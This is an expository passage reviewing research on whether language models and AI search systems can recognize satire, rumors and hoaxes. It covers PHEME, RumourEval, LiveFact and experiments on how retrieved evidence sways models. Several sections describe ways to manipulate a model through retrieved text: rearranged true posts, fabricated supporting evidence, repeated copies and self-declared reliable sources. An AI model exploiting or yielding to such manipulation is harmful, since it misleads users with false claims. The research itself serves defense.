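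The two tasks are very different, which probably explains why GPT-5.6 succeeded here while GPT-6 scored close to chance on the Romanian sentences. Gupta and colleagues supplied the headline and body of articles already identified as satire, left the names in and asked about the satire. Smădu and colleagues supplied one sentence with the names removed and asked whether it was satire. A search system's task combines parts of both, because it may have several paragraphs to work with but no assurance that they contain a joke.

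A model can also explain a joke without rating it as funny. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on 4,947 rounds from the party game Cards Against Humanity, in which players choose the funniest of ten cards to complete a phrase. The models chose the same card as the human player 13 to 18% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. They agreed with one another more often, partly because they shared preferences for certain topics. Their low agreement with people matters little for search, because a model can recognize that nobody should follow a joke's advice to eat rocks even if it rates the joke as unfunny.

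*Deceptive Humor* (2025) tests models on artificial comments that joke about fabricated claims. Seven older language models graded how satirical each comment was, and the best chose the right grade only 42% of the time. One model wrongly rated a comment that called nudity "the new immunity booster" as barely satirical. Current models would probably do better, but even a correct grade describes only the commenter's tone. A reader may also need to know that the claim behind the joke is false.

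### From a dataset to live search results

Many AI systems choose sources from titles and snippets, so results on full articles may be too optimistic. In a master's thesis at the University of Bergen, Ekren tested programs on 3,161 satirical and 3,161 genuine articles. The best accuracy was 98% on the article text but only 76% on headlines alone. Burfoot and Baldwin thought that people could recognize most of their satirical articles immediately from the headline. But in West and Horvitz's game, 8% of the unedited Onion headlines, including "Baltimore looking for safer city to host Super Bowl parade", were taken for serious news by most raters, and raters were evenly split on another 27%.

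There is less evidence about different languages and countries. *SaRoCo* (2021), which presents a collection of Romanian news articles, cites earlier work on French and Spanish satire, but scores from separate datasets can't show whether a skill transfers, because some datasets are harder than others. Gupta and colleagues used the same models and questions for two countries. All four small models identified the type of narrator more accurately in The Onion than in The Betoota Advocate. The models may be better at American satire in general, but with only one outlet from each country, the difference could also come from the two sites' styles.

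Time creates a similar problem. The German articles date from 2000 to 2018, and the random split put articles from the same period in both the training and test sets. A program could learn which politicians and scandals satirists were mocking in those years. McHardy and colleagues suggested studying time and region as further shortcuts. A system that answers questions about today's news has only older satire to learn from, so a fairer test would train on earlier years and test on later ones.

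Famous articles create the opposite problem. The training data of a large language model probably includes many Onion articles, along with discussions that identify them as satire, so a correct label could come from memorization. Many datasets, including West and Horvitz's pairs, are also public. McHardy and colleagues couldn't publish their articles for licensing reasons, so their web page, *Data and Implementation for German Satire Detection with Adversarial Training*, provides a list of web addresses instead. The original articles may still be in a model's training data.

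The GPT-5.6 results could have the same weakness. Gupta and colleagues report that the GPT models mostly answered without searching, so their answers were based on their training and the text of the article. Researchers could reduce the problem by testing models on satire published after their training ended. Such articles would also be more like the Klay Thompson joke, which was only hours old when Grok reported it.

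The biggest difference between these tests and live search is that the test question mentions satire. Smădu and colleagues asked models to choose between "satire" and "factual", but a user who asks how many rocks to eat gives no hint that a source might be a joke. The search system has to detect the satire on its own while it looks for an answer. A model could identify the Onion article as satire every time somebody asks and still use it as a source when the question is about nutrition.

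To find out how often that happens, researchers could give a model the same satirical article twice, once asking directly whether it is satire and once including it among search results for an ordinary question. Experiments with sarcastic passages in retrieved text come closer to the second situation. The search results should also include strange but genuine stories, such as the one headlined "Schlitz returns, drums up nostalgic drinkers", which West and Horvitz's players mistook for satire.

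## Rumor and hoax datasets and whether their lessons carry over

Rumor datasets contain the false names, misread videos and half-true reports that people post in the hours after an attack, which satire datasets leave out, because researchers build them from social media posts about events that were still unfolding. The best-known ones are from 2014 to 2020, before chatbots could search the web. Their value today depends on whether a model trained on old events can handle a new one.

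### How journalists labeled PHEME

The central rumor dataset is PHEME, a collection of Twitter threads about nine events between August 2014 and March 2015. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team built it. Journalists on the team followed the news and alerted the researchers when a story seemed likely to produce rumors. The researchers then recorded tweets about it from Twitter's live feed, selected those with many retweets and collected the replies.

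The journalists labeled the tweets once the facts were known. A tweet counted as a rumor if its claim was unverified when it was posted. The journalists grouped tweets that made the same claim, marked each claim true, false or unverified, and tried to find the tweet that resolved it.

Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018), in *All-in-one*, released an extended version with 6,425 threads and 105,354 tweets.

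| Event | Threads | Rumors | True | False | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie Hebdo shooting | 2,079 | 458 | 193 | 116 | 149 |
| Sydney café siege | 1,221 | 522 | 382 | 86 | 54 |
| Ferguson protests | 1,143 | 284 | 10 | 8 | 266 |
| Ottawa shooting | 890 | 470 | 329 | 72 | 69 |
| Germanwings plane crash | 469 | 238 | 94 | 111 | 33 |
| Putin's absence from public view | 238 | 126 | 0 | 9 | 117 |
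| Prince's secret Toronto concert | 233 | 229 | 0 | 222 | 7 |
| The Gurlitt art collection | 138 | 61 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| Michael Essien and Ebola | 14 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 6,425 | 2,402 | 1,067 | 638 | 697 |

Of these rumors, 1,067 turned out to be true and 638 false, so a program that detected and hid every rumor would have hidden more true reports than false ones. Many papers report how well a program separates rumors from other posts, but a high score on that task doesn't mean the program can recognize a hoax. Such a program could still help a chatbot decide when to say that a claim is unconfirmed.

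The Essien case is the closest PHEME comes to a prank. In October 2014 a Twitter user posted that the AC Milan footballer had caught Ebola, and Essien denied it. PHEME has only fourteen threads on the case, too few to train a program on, and the journalists' labels don't otherwise separate deliberate hoaxes from honest mistakes. All nine events in PHEME predate the earliest known posts blaming Sam Hyde for a shooting, which appeared in October 2015.

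The labels were hard to assign. A member of Kochkina's team who wasn't a journalist also judged the rumors from the five largest events and agreed with the journalists only 60 to 65% of the time. At least one label looks odd. *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020) quotes a PHEME post, labeled false, which said CTV News had confirmed that Canadian authorities gave US authorities the name Michael Zehaf-Bibeau in connection with the Ottawa shooting. That was the gunman's real name, though the label may refer to another detail, such as which government told which. A program that learned from this label to distrust the name would have wrongly dismissed accurate information.

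### From replies to a verdict

PHEME also supplied the material for RumourEval, a public competition that researchers held in 2017 and 2019. It split the job into two steps. In the first, a program sorts the replies to a rumor into four groups, which Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 8*, define as follows:

- Support: the reply backs the claim.
- Deny: the reply rejects it.
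- Query: the reply asks for more evidence.
- Comment: the reply doesn't help to establish whether the claim is true.

In the second step, the program judges whether the rumor is true or false, and it can use the sorted replies to do so.

Suppose somebody posts that the Millbrook bridge has collapsed. This invented thread has six replies, in order of arrival.

| Reply | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
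| 1 | A user's cousin has heard the same thing | Support |
| 2 | A user hopes that nobody was hurt | Comment |
| 3 | A user asks for a photograph | Query |
| 4 | A resident drove across the bridge two minutes ago | Deny |
| 5 | A user jokes about the troll who lives underneath | Comment |
| 6 | A user links to a county traffic page that lists the bridge as open | Deny |

A very simple rule for the second step would be:

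score = share of replies that support − share that deny

A positive score means "true" and a negative one "false". Here the score is 1/6 − 2/6 = −1/6, so the program correctly classifies the rumor as false. But if six friends of the original poster post that they heard the bridge fall, the score becomes 7/12 − 2/12 = 5/12, and the verdict changes to true. A coordinated prank can therefore defeat this rule unless other software detects that the accounts are working together.

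The rule also gives the county traffic page no more weight than the cousin. Counting links wouldn't fix that, because it would favor replies that support a rumor. *PHEMEPlus* (2022), which adds news articles to PHEME, reports that 33% of supporting replies contained a link, compared with 8% of denials. The program would have to read the linked pages.

Real systems learn their rules from labeled threads. One of them, NileTMRG, tied for the best accuracy on the second step in 2017. It used the words of the original tweet, the proportions of replies that supported, denied and queried it, and whether the tweet had a link or a hashtag.

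The 2017 results were poor. On the first step, the best of eight teams labeled 78.4% of posts correctly, but a program that always answered "comment" would have scored 74.1%. On the second, the two best teams scored 53.6%, while the organizers got 57.1% by always giving the most common answer, a difference of one rumor in a test of only 28.

*RumourEval 2019* (Gorrell, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2018) proposed adding Reddit threads for the next round and ignoring comments when scoring the first step, so that teams couldn't do well by guessing "comment". The organizers received 22 entries, according to *SemEval-2019 Task 7* (Gorrell, Kochkina and colleagues, 2019). One entry, described in *CLEARumor at SemEval-2019 Task 7* (Baris, 2019), reached an F1 score of 0.45 for sorting replies and 0.30 for judging rumors. The competition then ended, according to *Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language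 Models* (2024), so it had no round in the era of chatbots.

### Why a new event is so much harder

Some programs have scored much higher on rumor datasets, often because the researchers split the posts at random. Posts about each event then appear in both the training and test sets, so the program can learn the details of the event instead of what a false report looks like.

*Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) gives an example from Twitter15, another rumor dataset. Twitter15 has 80 posts about the death of the actor Paul Walker, all labeled "true", and 78 of them contain the words "paul walker". A program that sees most of these posts in training can label the rest correctly from the name alone. Some training and test posts also have identical text.

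Wu and Hooi tested eight programs on three datasets, first with posts about the same events in both the training and test data, then with test events that did not appear in the training posts. The table gives the accuracy of the worst and best programs. The datasets have four labels in roughly equal numbers, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Dataset | Events mixed | Test events unseen |
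|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74–89% | 31–43% |
| Twitter16 | 73–90% | 29–44% |
| PHEME | 58–69% | 37–43% |

*Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* ran a similar check with one program on PHEME. The program's macro-averaged F1 score was 0.774 with a random split and 0.395 on unseen events. Macro-averaging takes the average of the scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

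Kochkina and colleagues trained on four of PHEME's five largest events and tested on the fifth, repeating this for each event. Their best program had an accuracy of 49%, while always answering "true" would have scored 51%. It recognized the other labels better than that baseline did, but it was still bad at recognizing false rumors, the label that matters most for hoaxes. Its score for them ranged from 0.36 on the plane crash to zero on Ferguson.

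Satire detectors have the same weakness when they learn to recognize The Onion, except that here the shortcut is the event instead of the publisher. The problem is more serious for live answers, because a search engine will probably encounter The Onion again, but the next attack will happen in a different place and involve different people. The relevant scores are therefore those on unseen events, which are only modestly better than guessing.

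Wu and Hooi recovered some of the lost accuracy by looking at who posted each claim. Most accounts in Twitter15 posted claims of mainly one kind, so their program also read other posts by the same account. That raised accuracy on unseen events by about 14% on average compared with the best competing program. But the method has few other posts to read when a prankster opens a new account, and it could mislead when a usually reliable account makes a mistake, as CNN's did with Hyde's name.

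Splitting the posts by date also makes the test realistic. *It's about Time* (2023) trains programs on the earliest 70% of a dataset's rumors and tests them on the latest 20%.

### How much replies help, and when

Replies are most useful after somebody has found out the truth. Zubiaga and colleagues found that Twitter users were reasonably good at telling true rumors from false ones after a debunking or confirmation, but before that they tended to support whatever rumor they were replying to. In the bridge example, the first reply supports the claim, so the simple rule would have output "true" from then until the resident's denial brought the score to zero.

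A model that waits for better replies will probably not identify a false rumor until most of the people who were going to share the original post have done so. In PHEME, the typical true rumor took about two hours to resolve, but the typical false one took more than 14 hours. Posts about unresolved rumors got many of their retweets in the first few minutes, and the surge faded in less than 20 minutes.

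The meaning of a doubtful reply may also depend on when it is posted. *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* suggests that disbelief is normal when a claim first appears, even if the claim is true, whereas doubts that persist hours later are more likely to mean the claim is false. Telling the program how long after the original post each reply arrived raised its F1 score on unseen PHEME events slightly, from 0.379 to 0.395.

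Early detection means deciding when enough replies have arrived to judge a rumor. In *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent*, Zeng, Shao and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network to make that decision. After each new post, the network either waits for more or stops. When it stops, a language model reads everything posted so far and predicts whether the thread is about a rumor.

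To train the small network, the researchers had the language model rejudge each of 50 labeled threads after every post. They showed the network three patterns: the point after which the model stayed right, the first point at which it was right, and the point after which it stayed wrong. The network learned to imitate the first two and avoid the third.

The table shows macro-averaged F1 scores on PHEME.

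| Language model | First post only | At the chosen moment | Share of posts read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.457 | 0.478 | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.571 | 0.590 | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.604 | 0.646 | 21% |

The replies helped only a little. The gain was larger on a dataset of claims from a fact-checking website, where GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.535 to 0.702 after it read about half the posts. People may argue more openly about such claims. The word "fake" appears in the threads of only 2% of claims in PHEME, compared with 14% in Twitter15.

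Even an explicit mention of satire can mislead. In one thread about a news report that many vegetarians secretly eat meat, a user replied that it could be an Onion article. The report came from HuffPost, and the dataset labels the claim unverified, not satire.

The timing network, which decides when the model should stop reading, didn't transfer well to new events. Zeng and colleagues trained it on PHEME and tested it on rumors about COVID-19. GPT-4o mini scored 0.521 with the network, compared with 0.578 when it read only the first post.

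### Two older hoax collections

Two datasets contain deliberate hoaxes, which makes them closer to pranks than PHEME is. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied more than 20,000 Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes. Most disappeared quickly, but a few lasted for years and other websites cited them.

The researchers showed people pairs of articles, one a hoax and one genuine, and asked which was the hoax. People chose correctly 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier got 86% of the same pairs right. People often trusted articles that were long and well formatted, qualities that are easy to fake. The classifier could also use information that was harder to fake, such as the creator's experience on Wikipedia and how the article's links fitted into the rest of the encyclopedia.

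A chatbot that reads only an article's text is in a position more like that of the people in this experiment than that of the classifier. Half of the articles were hoaxes, so the scores, like those from other balanced tests, are a poor guide to performance on a live information stream.

For *Fool's Errand* (2019), Dearden and Baron collected more than 500 April Fools' articles from some 370 websites, published over 14 years, and compared them with genuine news and a separate collection of fake news. Both the April Fools' articles and the fake news used simpler language and more first-person pronouns, such as "we", than genuine news did. Compared with genuine news, the April Fools' articles also gave fewer details such as names, places, dates and times, whereas the fake news contained more proper nouns, such as politicians' names.

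This study includes a rare direct test of whether learning to spot jokes helps a classifier spot other falsehoods. The classifier identified April Fools' articles with 75% accuracy. When it was trained on those articles and tested on fake news, its accuracy was about 65%, compared with 72% for one trained on fake news. Some of the skill transferred, but 65% is far too low for a system that has to decide what to repeat.

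However, a lack of detail is a poor way to identify false names. Posts blaming Hyde or his variants typically give a full name, an age or a political label, and a source. The Crabtree article had a day, a time, a profession and a quotation from the prime minister. A detector that associated missing details with hoaxes would have rated these posts as more credible than a post from a genuine witness who wrote only that there had been shots.

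### What language models score

Modern language models don't solve the older tasks with just a basic prompt. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) reports DeepSeek-V3's results with such a prompt on PHEME's five largest events.

| Event | Rumors recognized | Other posts recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie Hebdo shooting | 16% | 83% |
| Ferguson protests | 42% | 90% |
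| Germanwings plane crash | 23% | 92% |
| Ottawa shooting | 17% | 88% |
| Sydney café siege | 33% | 78% |

Across all five events, the model would have caught about a quarter of the rumors. It would also have wrongly flagged about 580 of the 3,830 other threads, so fewer than half of the threads it flagged would have been rumors.

The word "rumor" may be part of the trouble. In everyday use it often suggests a false or doubtful claim, but PHEME's journalists also applied it to accurate reports that nobody had verified yet. A model could therefore understand a thread and still be marked wrong. Asking whether any official source had confirmed the claim would be a clearer question, and a more useful one for a chatbot.

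The same study combined DeepSeek-V3 with a graph neural network, a program that learns from who replied to whom. The language model estimated how strongly each chain of replies pointed to a rumor, and the graph network used those estimates in its final decision. The average F1 score across the five events rose from 0.83 for the graph network alone to 0.91 for the combination. But the researchers pooled the events before splitting the threads into training and test sets, so both sets contained threads from the same events. The score would probably be much lower on threads about a new attack.

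Fine-tuned models also did better at sorting replies. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested how well models could classify Reddit users' responses to misinformation. RoBERTa, a small model fine-tuned for the task, reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.62. The best of the zero-shot models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash Lite 2.5, reached 0.50. The gap was widest for replies from people who believed the falsehood, where RoBERTa scored 0.52 and no zero-shot model with balanced results exceeded 0.34.

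Missing those replies would distort a verdict based on counting. In the bridge thread, a model that read the cousin's story as a neutral comment would find no support for the rumor. That makes the right answer more likely in this case, but the same mistake would make true rumors look false. Fine-tuning is easier to recommend for sorting replies than for judging rumors, because people question and deny claims in similar words from one event to the next.

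*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes CoPHEME, a version of PHEME that tests manipulation, with 4,950 pieces of evidence and 1,090 rumors that were false or unverified. A program selects and arranges accurate posts from an event so that they point toward one of the rumors, without presenting the rumor as fact. Language models read the feed and then judge the rumor. As the paper's title indicates, true posts can mislead them. A detector that checks posts one at a time could not stop this, since each post would pass.

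### Do the models already know how the events ended?

Every PHEME event ended years before developers trained the language models in these studies. A current model's training data probably includes many accounts of the Ottawa shooting, along with reports that Putin reappeared and that Essien didn't have Ebola. The model can label these rumors from memory, which no model can do on the day of an attack. *RAEmoLLM* (2024) calls this data leakage and gives an example from another dataset. When asked about an item on Alex Jones apologizing for promoting the Pizzagate conspiracy theory, GPT-4o replied that the story probably came from a major news outlet. It is hard to tell from one answer whether the model had memorized the coverage or just made a reasonable guess.

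A model's memory of an event should help it judge whether a rumor was true, but could make it worse at recognizing which posts were rumors, because a report that was uncertain in 2014 now looks like an established fact. DeepSeek-V3's results partly fit this explanation. It recognized 42% of the rumors about Ferguson, nearly all of which remained unverified, but only 17% of those about Ottawa, most of which proved true. The Charlie Hebdo result doesn't fit, because the model recognized only 16% of those rumors even though fewer than half proved true.

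The obvious solution is to test models on events from after their training ended, but that date can be hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the training cutoff often differs considerably from the release date, and that many models have several partial cutoffs from different stages of training. Researchers also have to control what a model can look up, because a chatbot with unrestricted search could read how the story ended. RumourEval's organizers did this in 2017 by supplying Wikipedia articles as they stood before each tweet.

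Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built *LiveFact*, a test that deals with both problems. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 4,392 claims about them, which people then checked. For each event, they gathered the evidence available at three points: three days before the headline, the day of the headline and three days after it. The correct answer to a claim can change as the evidence grows.

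| Evidence available up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| The day of the headline | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

The older datasets lacked the "ambiguous" column. A true claim counts as ambiguous until enough evidence supports it, so a model gets credit for labeling it ambiguous before then. Xu and colleagues also score the models against the final truth, which penalizes that label.

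They tested 22 models. The best overall score was 72.4%, from a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 released in July 2025, four months before the events. Capable models often answered "ambiguous" when the earliest evidence couldn't settle a claim. This is the most encouraging result on rumors so far, because "nobody has confirmed this" is the right answer in the first hours after an attack. But 84% of the correct answers at the earliest stage were "ambiguous", so a program that always gave that answer, without reading any evidence, would score higher there than the best model's 72.4% overall.

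To check for memorization, the researchers replaced the names in each claim and its evidence with invented ones, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump", and asked again. They combined the results in one number:

memorization indicator = drop in score × share of answers that changed × 100

If accuracy fell from 72% to 68% and 10% of the answers changed, the indicator would be 0.04 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.4. A model that relied only on the evidence would score about zero.

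But relying on memory is sometimes useful. Memorized facts about Sam Hyde give a model good reason to doubt a post that names him as a gunman, and replacing his name would remove that reason. Xu and colleagues' check is a good test of whether a model can reason about an unfamiliar person like Michael Mallinson. For names that pranksters reuse, researchers would need to test the model with and without the name and treat the difference as useful knowledge.

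LiveFact's false claims also lack the fake accounts, joking replies and copied posts that surround a real prank, because a language model wrote them from news coverage. The dataset's evidence advances in three-day steps, whereas in Sydney less than three hours passed between the earliest known post of the Crabtree article and Grok's first reply naming him.

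## Experiments on how models weigh the text they retrieve

LiveFact varies how much evidence a model receives. Other laboratory studies keep the evidence nearly constant and change one feature, such as its tone, its source or the number of copies. If the answer changes, that feature is the likely cause. Incident reports rarely isolate a cause this way, because several things may have gone wrong at once, as with Google's advice to eat rocks.

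### Relevance matters more than style

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied questions on which real websites disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They collected web pages on both sides through Google and took the most relevant passage from each. They gave a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", in both orders, and recorded which answer it gave. A passage's win rate is how often the model's answer agreed with it. The dataset for Llama 2, one of five models tested, had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

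Stylistic changes such as adding scientific references or making a passage sound more objective left its win rate about the same or lowered it. But adding a sentence at the top saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. For every model except GPT-4, passages that closely matched the question in meaning also tended to win. This tendency would favor a hoax about an invented person such as Edward Crabtree.

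The researchers left out web addresses and publication dates and told the models to use only the supplied text, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the models would have used those clues well. Wan and colleagues suggested telling models which sources are trustworthy, or limiting searches to such sources, but didn't test either. They found that a model's ratings of how convincing passages were didn't predict which passages would sway its answers.

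### When a page contradicts what a model knows

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. The researchers paired each question with a document containing the answer, then altered that answer to varying degrees. For example, Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

When GPT-4o had answered a question correctly without a document and was then given one containing a false answer, it adopted the false answer 61% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. The models were less likely to adopt false answers that differed greatly from the correct one. For example, GPT-4o adopted Sevastopol as the birthplace of a man born in Simferopol, but did not adopt "Simpsonsopolis".

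This is encouraging for absurd jokes, but "Samuel Haider" is an ordinary name. A model also needs some relevant knowledge to resist a false document. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 63% of the sports questions correctly but only 9% of the news questions. With the right document, its score on news rose to 97%, so its answers about recent events depended almost entirely on the text it was given.

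Wu and colleagues' remedy is to have the model answer with and without the document, then keep the answer with the higher confidence. After the researchers adjusted for models generally being more confident when they have a document, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, but its rate of sticking to a wrong answer despite a correct document also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. This is a serious drawback for news, because the method could keep a model's confident but outdated answer that Charlie Kirk is alive even when the model is given a true report of his death.

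Fabricated evidence can also mislead a model about claims it would otherwise reject. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) drew 250 false claims from 16 datasets, including PHEME and RumourEval, and used only claims that GPT-4.1 could identify as false. Adding made-up supporting evidence still increased models' belief in these claims. A model that scores well on a rumor dataset may therefore still be misled when somebody writes a convincing article to support a rumor.

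### Sarcastic passages

*Emotional RAG LLMs* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called Reading with Intent. It used questions that models could answer from Wikipedia passages. Other language models rewrote those passages sarcastically, keeping the facts in some and changing them in others. The models being tested then answered each question from ten passages.

| Model | Original passages | All passages sarcastic but true | False sarcastic passages before true ones |
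|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.6% | 45.4% | 41.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.9% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 8B | 46.3% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| Mistral Large | 46.4% | 47.0% | 43.9% |

Sarcasm alone lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points, so these models could usually find a fact in a sarcastic passage. False sarcastic passages lowered it by 2.5 to 5.9 points. The order of the passages also affected accuracy. When the false passages came after the true ones, Llama 2 7B scored 45.5%, almost the same as with no sarcasm.

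The experiment did not test the same false passages in a neutral tone, so nobody can tell whether the sarcasm made the models less likely to accept the false claims or had no effect.

Reichman and colleagues tried three remedies, including a prompt asking the model to consider the tone and intent of each passage, and tags from a separate detector marking each passage as sarcastic or not. Together, the prompt and tags raised Llama 2 7B's score on the hardest set from 41.4% to 48.2%, but lowered Llama 2 70B's from 45.0% to 42.7%. The Mistral models gained less than a point.

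Better detection would hardly have helped, because the detector was already right about 97% of the time and perfectly accurate tags produced almost identical scores. This matters for the question of whether skill at labeling satire carries over to other tasks, since the models often failed to benefit from nearly perfect labels.

The third remedy was to rewrite each passage in a neutral tone before the model read it. This helped both Llama models on the hardest set, but neither Mistral model. It could also be dangerous. In one example, the rewriting program turned a sarcastic complaint about somebody "lying" about "Glorious Best Buy", whose computer was "only $1999.99", into a plain statement of the computer's price. The same treatment could turn The Onion's article about rocks into sincere dietary advice. *Reading with Intent* (2025), a follow-up, tests neutral rewriting together with the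 tags, which record the original tone.

### Notices that a text is false

The bixonimania papers openly stated that they were made up, but it isn't clear that the chatbots had read that statement. The closest controlled experiment, *Believe It or Not* (2025), tested training rather than search. Researchers trained models on synthetic documents that contained false facts. A disclaimer at the top of every document didn't reduce how much the models absorbed, even when it identified the false parts. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognized the disclaimers.

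This result suggests that labels won't reliably stop a model from believing jokes in its training data. Labels may work better when a model reads them while answering a question. Researchers could test this by giving models the same retrieved page with and without the words "this is fiction". *The SMeL Test* has suitable material, since it presents invented facts in the style of Encyclopedia Britannica, The New York Times and fanfiction.net, a site for amateur fiction.

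### Sources and dates

Models respond to who published a claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 downloadable models pairs of tables about invented people, places and organizations. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the researchers measured how adding invented sources changed the models' answers. Overall, the models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

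Most of the models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when they had that option, although nothing in the tables could settle the question. Choosing an answer anyway would be harmful after an attack if two posts named different suspects and the police had named nobody.

Some models also respond strongly to a source's stated reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a source gave a wrong answer and the prompt included a figure for how often that source was right. When the figure rose from 20% to 90%, Google's Gemma followed the source 58.6% of the time, up from 1.3%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, and a GPT model's only from 7.4% to 9.6%. Qwen followed the source about a quarter of the time regardless of the figure.

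Trusting a source with a good record is often sensible, but the models' only evidence of that record was a statement in the prompt. A hoax site can describe itself as reliable, as r/poisonai does.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models were particularly likely to follow a false claim when it appeared as the official output of a lookup tool. Search results often reach a model as tool output, so a hoax might gain some credibility just by appearing in them.

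Dates can change which passages a model uses. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and Chen (2025) added artificial publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them. The models consistently moved passages with newer dates up, in one case by 95 places. When the models compared two equally relevant passages, adding dates reversed up to 25% of their preferences on average. Favoring new pages makes sense for news and could help a correction outrank the original hoax, but it could also help a new post blaming Sam Hyde outrank years of fact checks.

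### Why copies aren't extra witnesses

Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true, so its odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that a report of it is five times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by five:

odds after n independent reports = (1 ÷ 99) × 5ⁿ

After one report, the odds are 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. After three independent reports, they are 125 to 99, or about 56%.

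Three copies of one report leave the probability that it is true at about 5%. A website that automatically republishes another site's stories would copy this one whether it was true or false, so the copy doesn't change the odds. A system that mistook ten copies for ten independent reports would calculate a probability above 99.99%.

Real cases are less clear-cut. An editor who checks a story before reprinting it adds some evidence, but several reporters may write separate stories based on the same mistaken police source. Different wording doesn't prove that sources are independent, since 50 pranksters can each write their own version of the same joke.

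Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could overturn the models' preference for reliable sources. They gave the models conflicting tables from a government agency and a social media user, then showed the user's table twice under the same name. All 13 models then favored the user. But when the user's table appeared only once, attributed to two users, the models still favored the government. Repeating the text evidently influenced them more than attributing it to more people.

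Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without repeated text, and prompted it to consider credibility. When the model compared a government source with unattributed information, the combination reduced the effect of repetition by 79% and kept 73% of the model's original preference for the government.

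In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested the effect of copies more directly. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, with reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. This table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies with a note that they are one source |
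|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Copies had a very large effect on the two smaller models, Llama and phi4, while the note made no significant difference to either. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more claims with three copies than with one report, but the increase was not statistically significant. It accepted every claim that had three differently worded reports.

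With the note, an ideal model would treat three copies like one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead rejected every claim, including true claims about invented people. A warning about copies could therefore lead models to dismiss true stories, because accurate wire stories also appear on many sites. Metales and colleagues found that 19% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because the outlets used the same news agency, had the same owner or licensed the same content.

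To counter this, the researchers grouped copies together and showed the model only the earliest report from each group. In a test with false claims inserted into real articles, phi4 went from accepting more than half of the copied claims to accepting 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 went from more than half to 7%, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

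Software that compared wording missed every copy that a language model had rewritten, so the researchers also checked how many new names, dates and numbers each report contained. This check lowered phi4's acceptance of rewritten claims to 14%. But the check recognized only 17% of ordinary news reports that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. Neither method works against outlets that agree on a falsehood and write separate stories about it, which is essentially what happens in a coordinated prank.

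### Do newer models behave differently?

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models, including several from 2026. In the main experiment, a source that had been right in seven of eight earlier reports disagreed with one that had been right in four of eight. The researchers asked the models which source had the better record and, separately, which claim had more support. Then they swapped the records and measured how much the answer about support changed. They also varied whether the reports came from separate observations and which report came first in the text.

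The last three columns show the size of each effect on the models' choices, in percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Swapping the records | Separate observations | Order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
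| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 |

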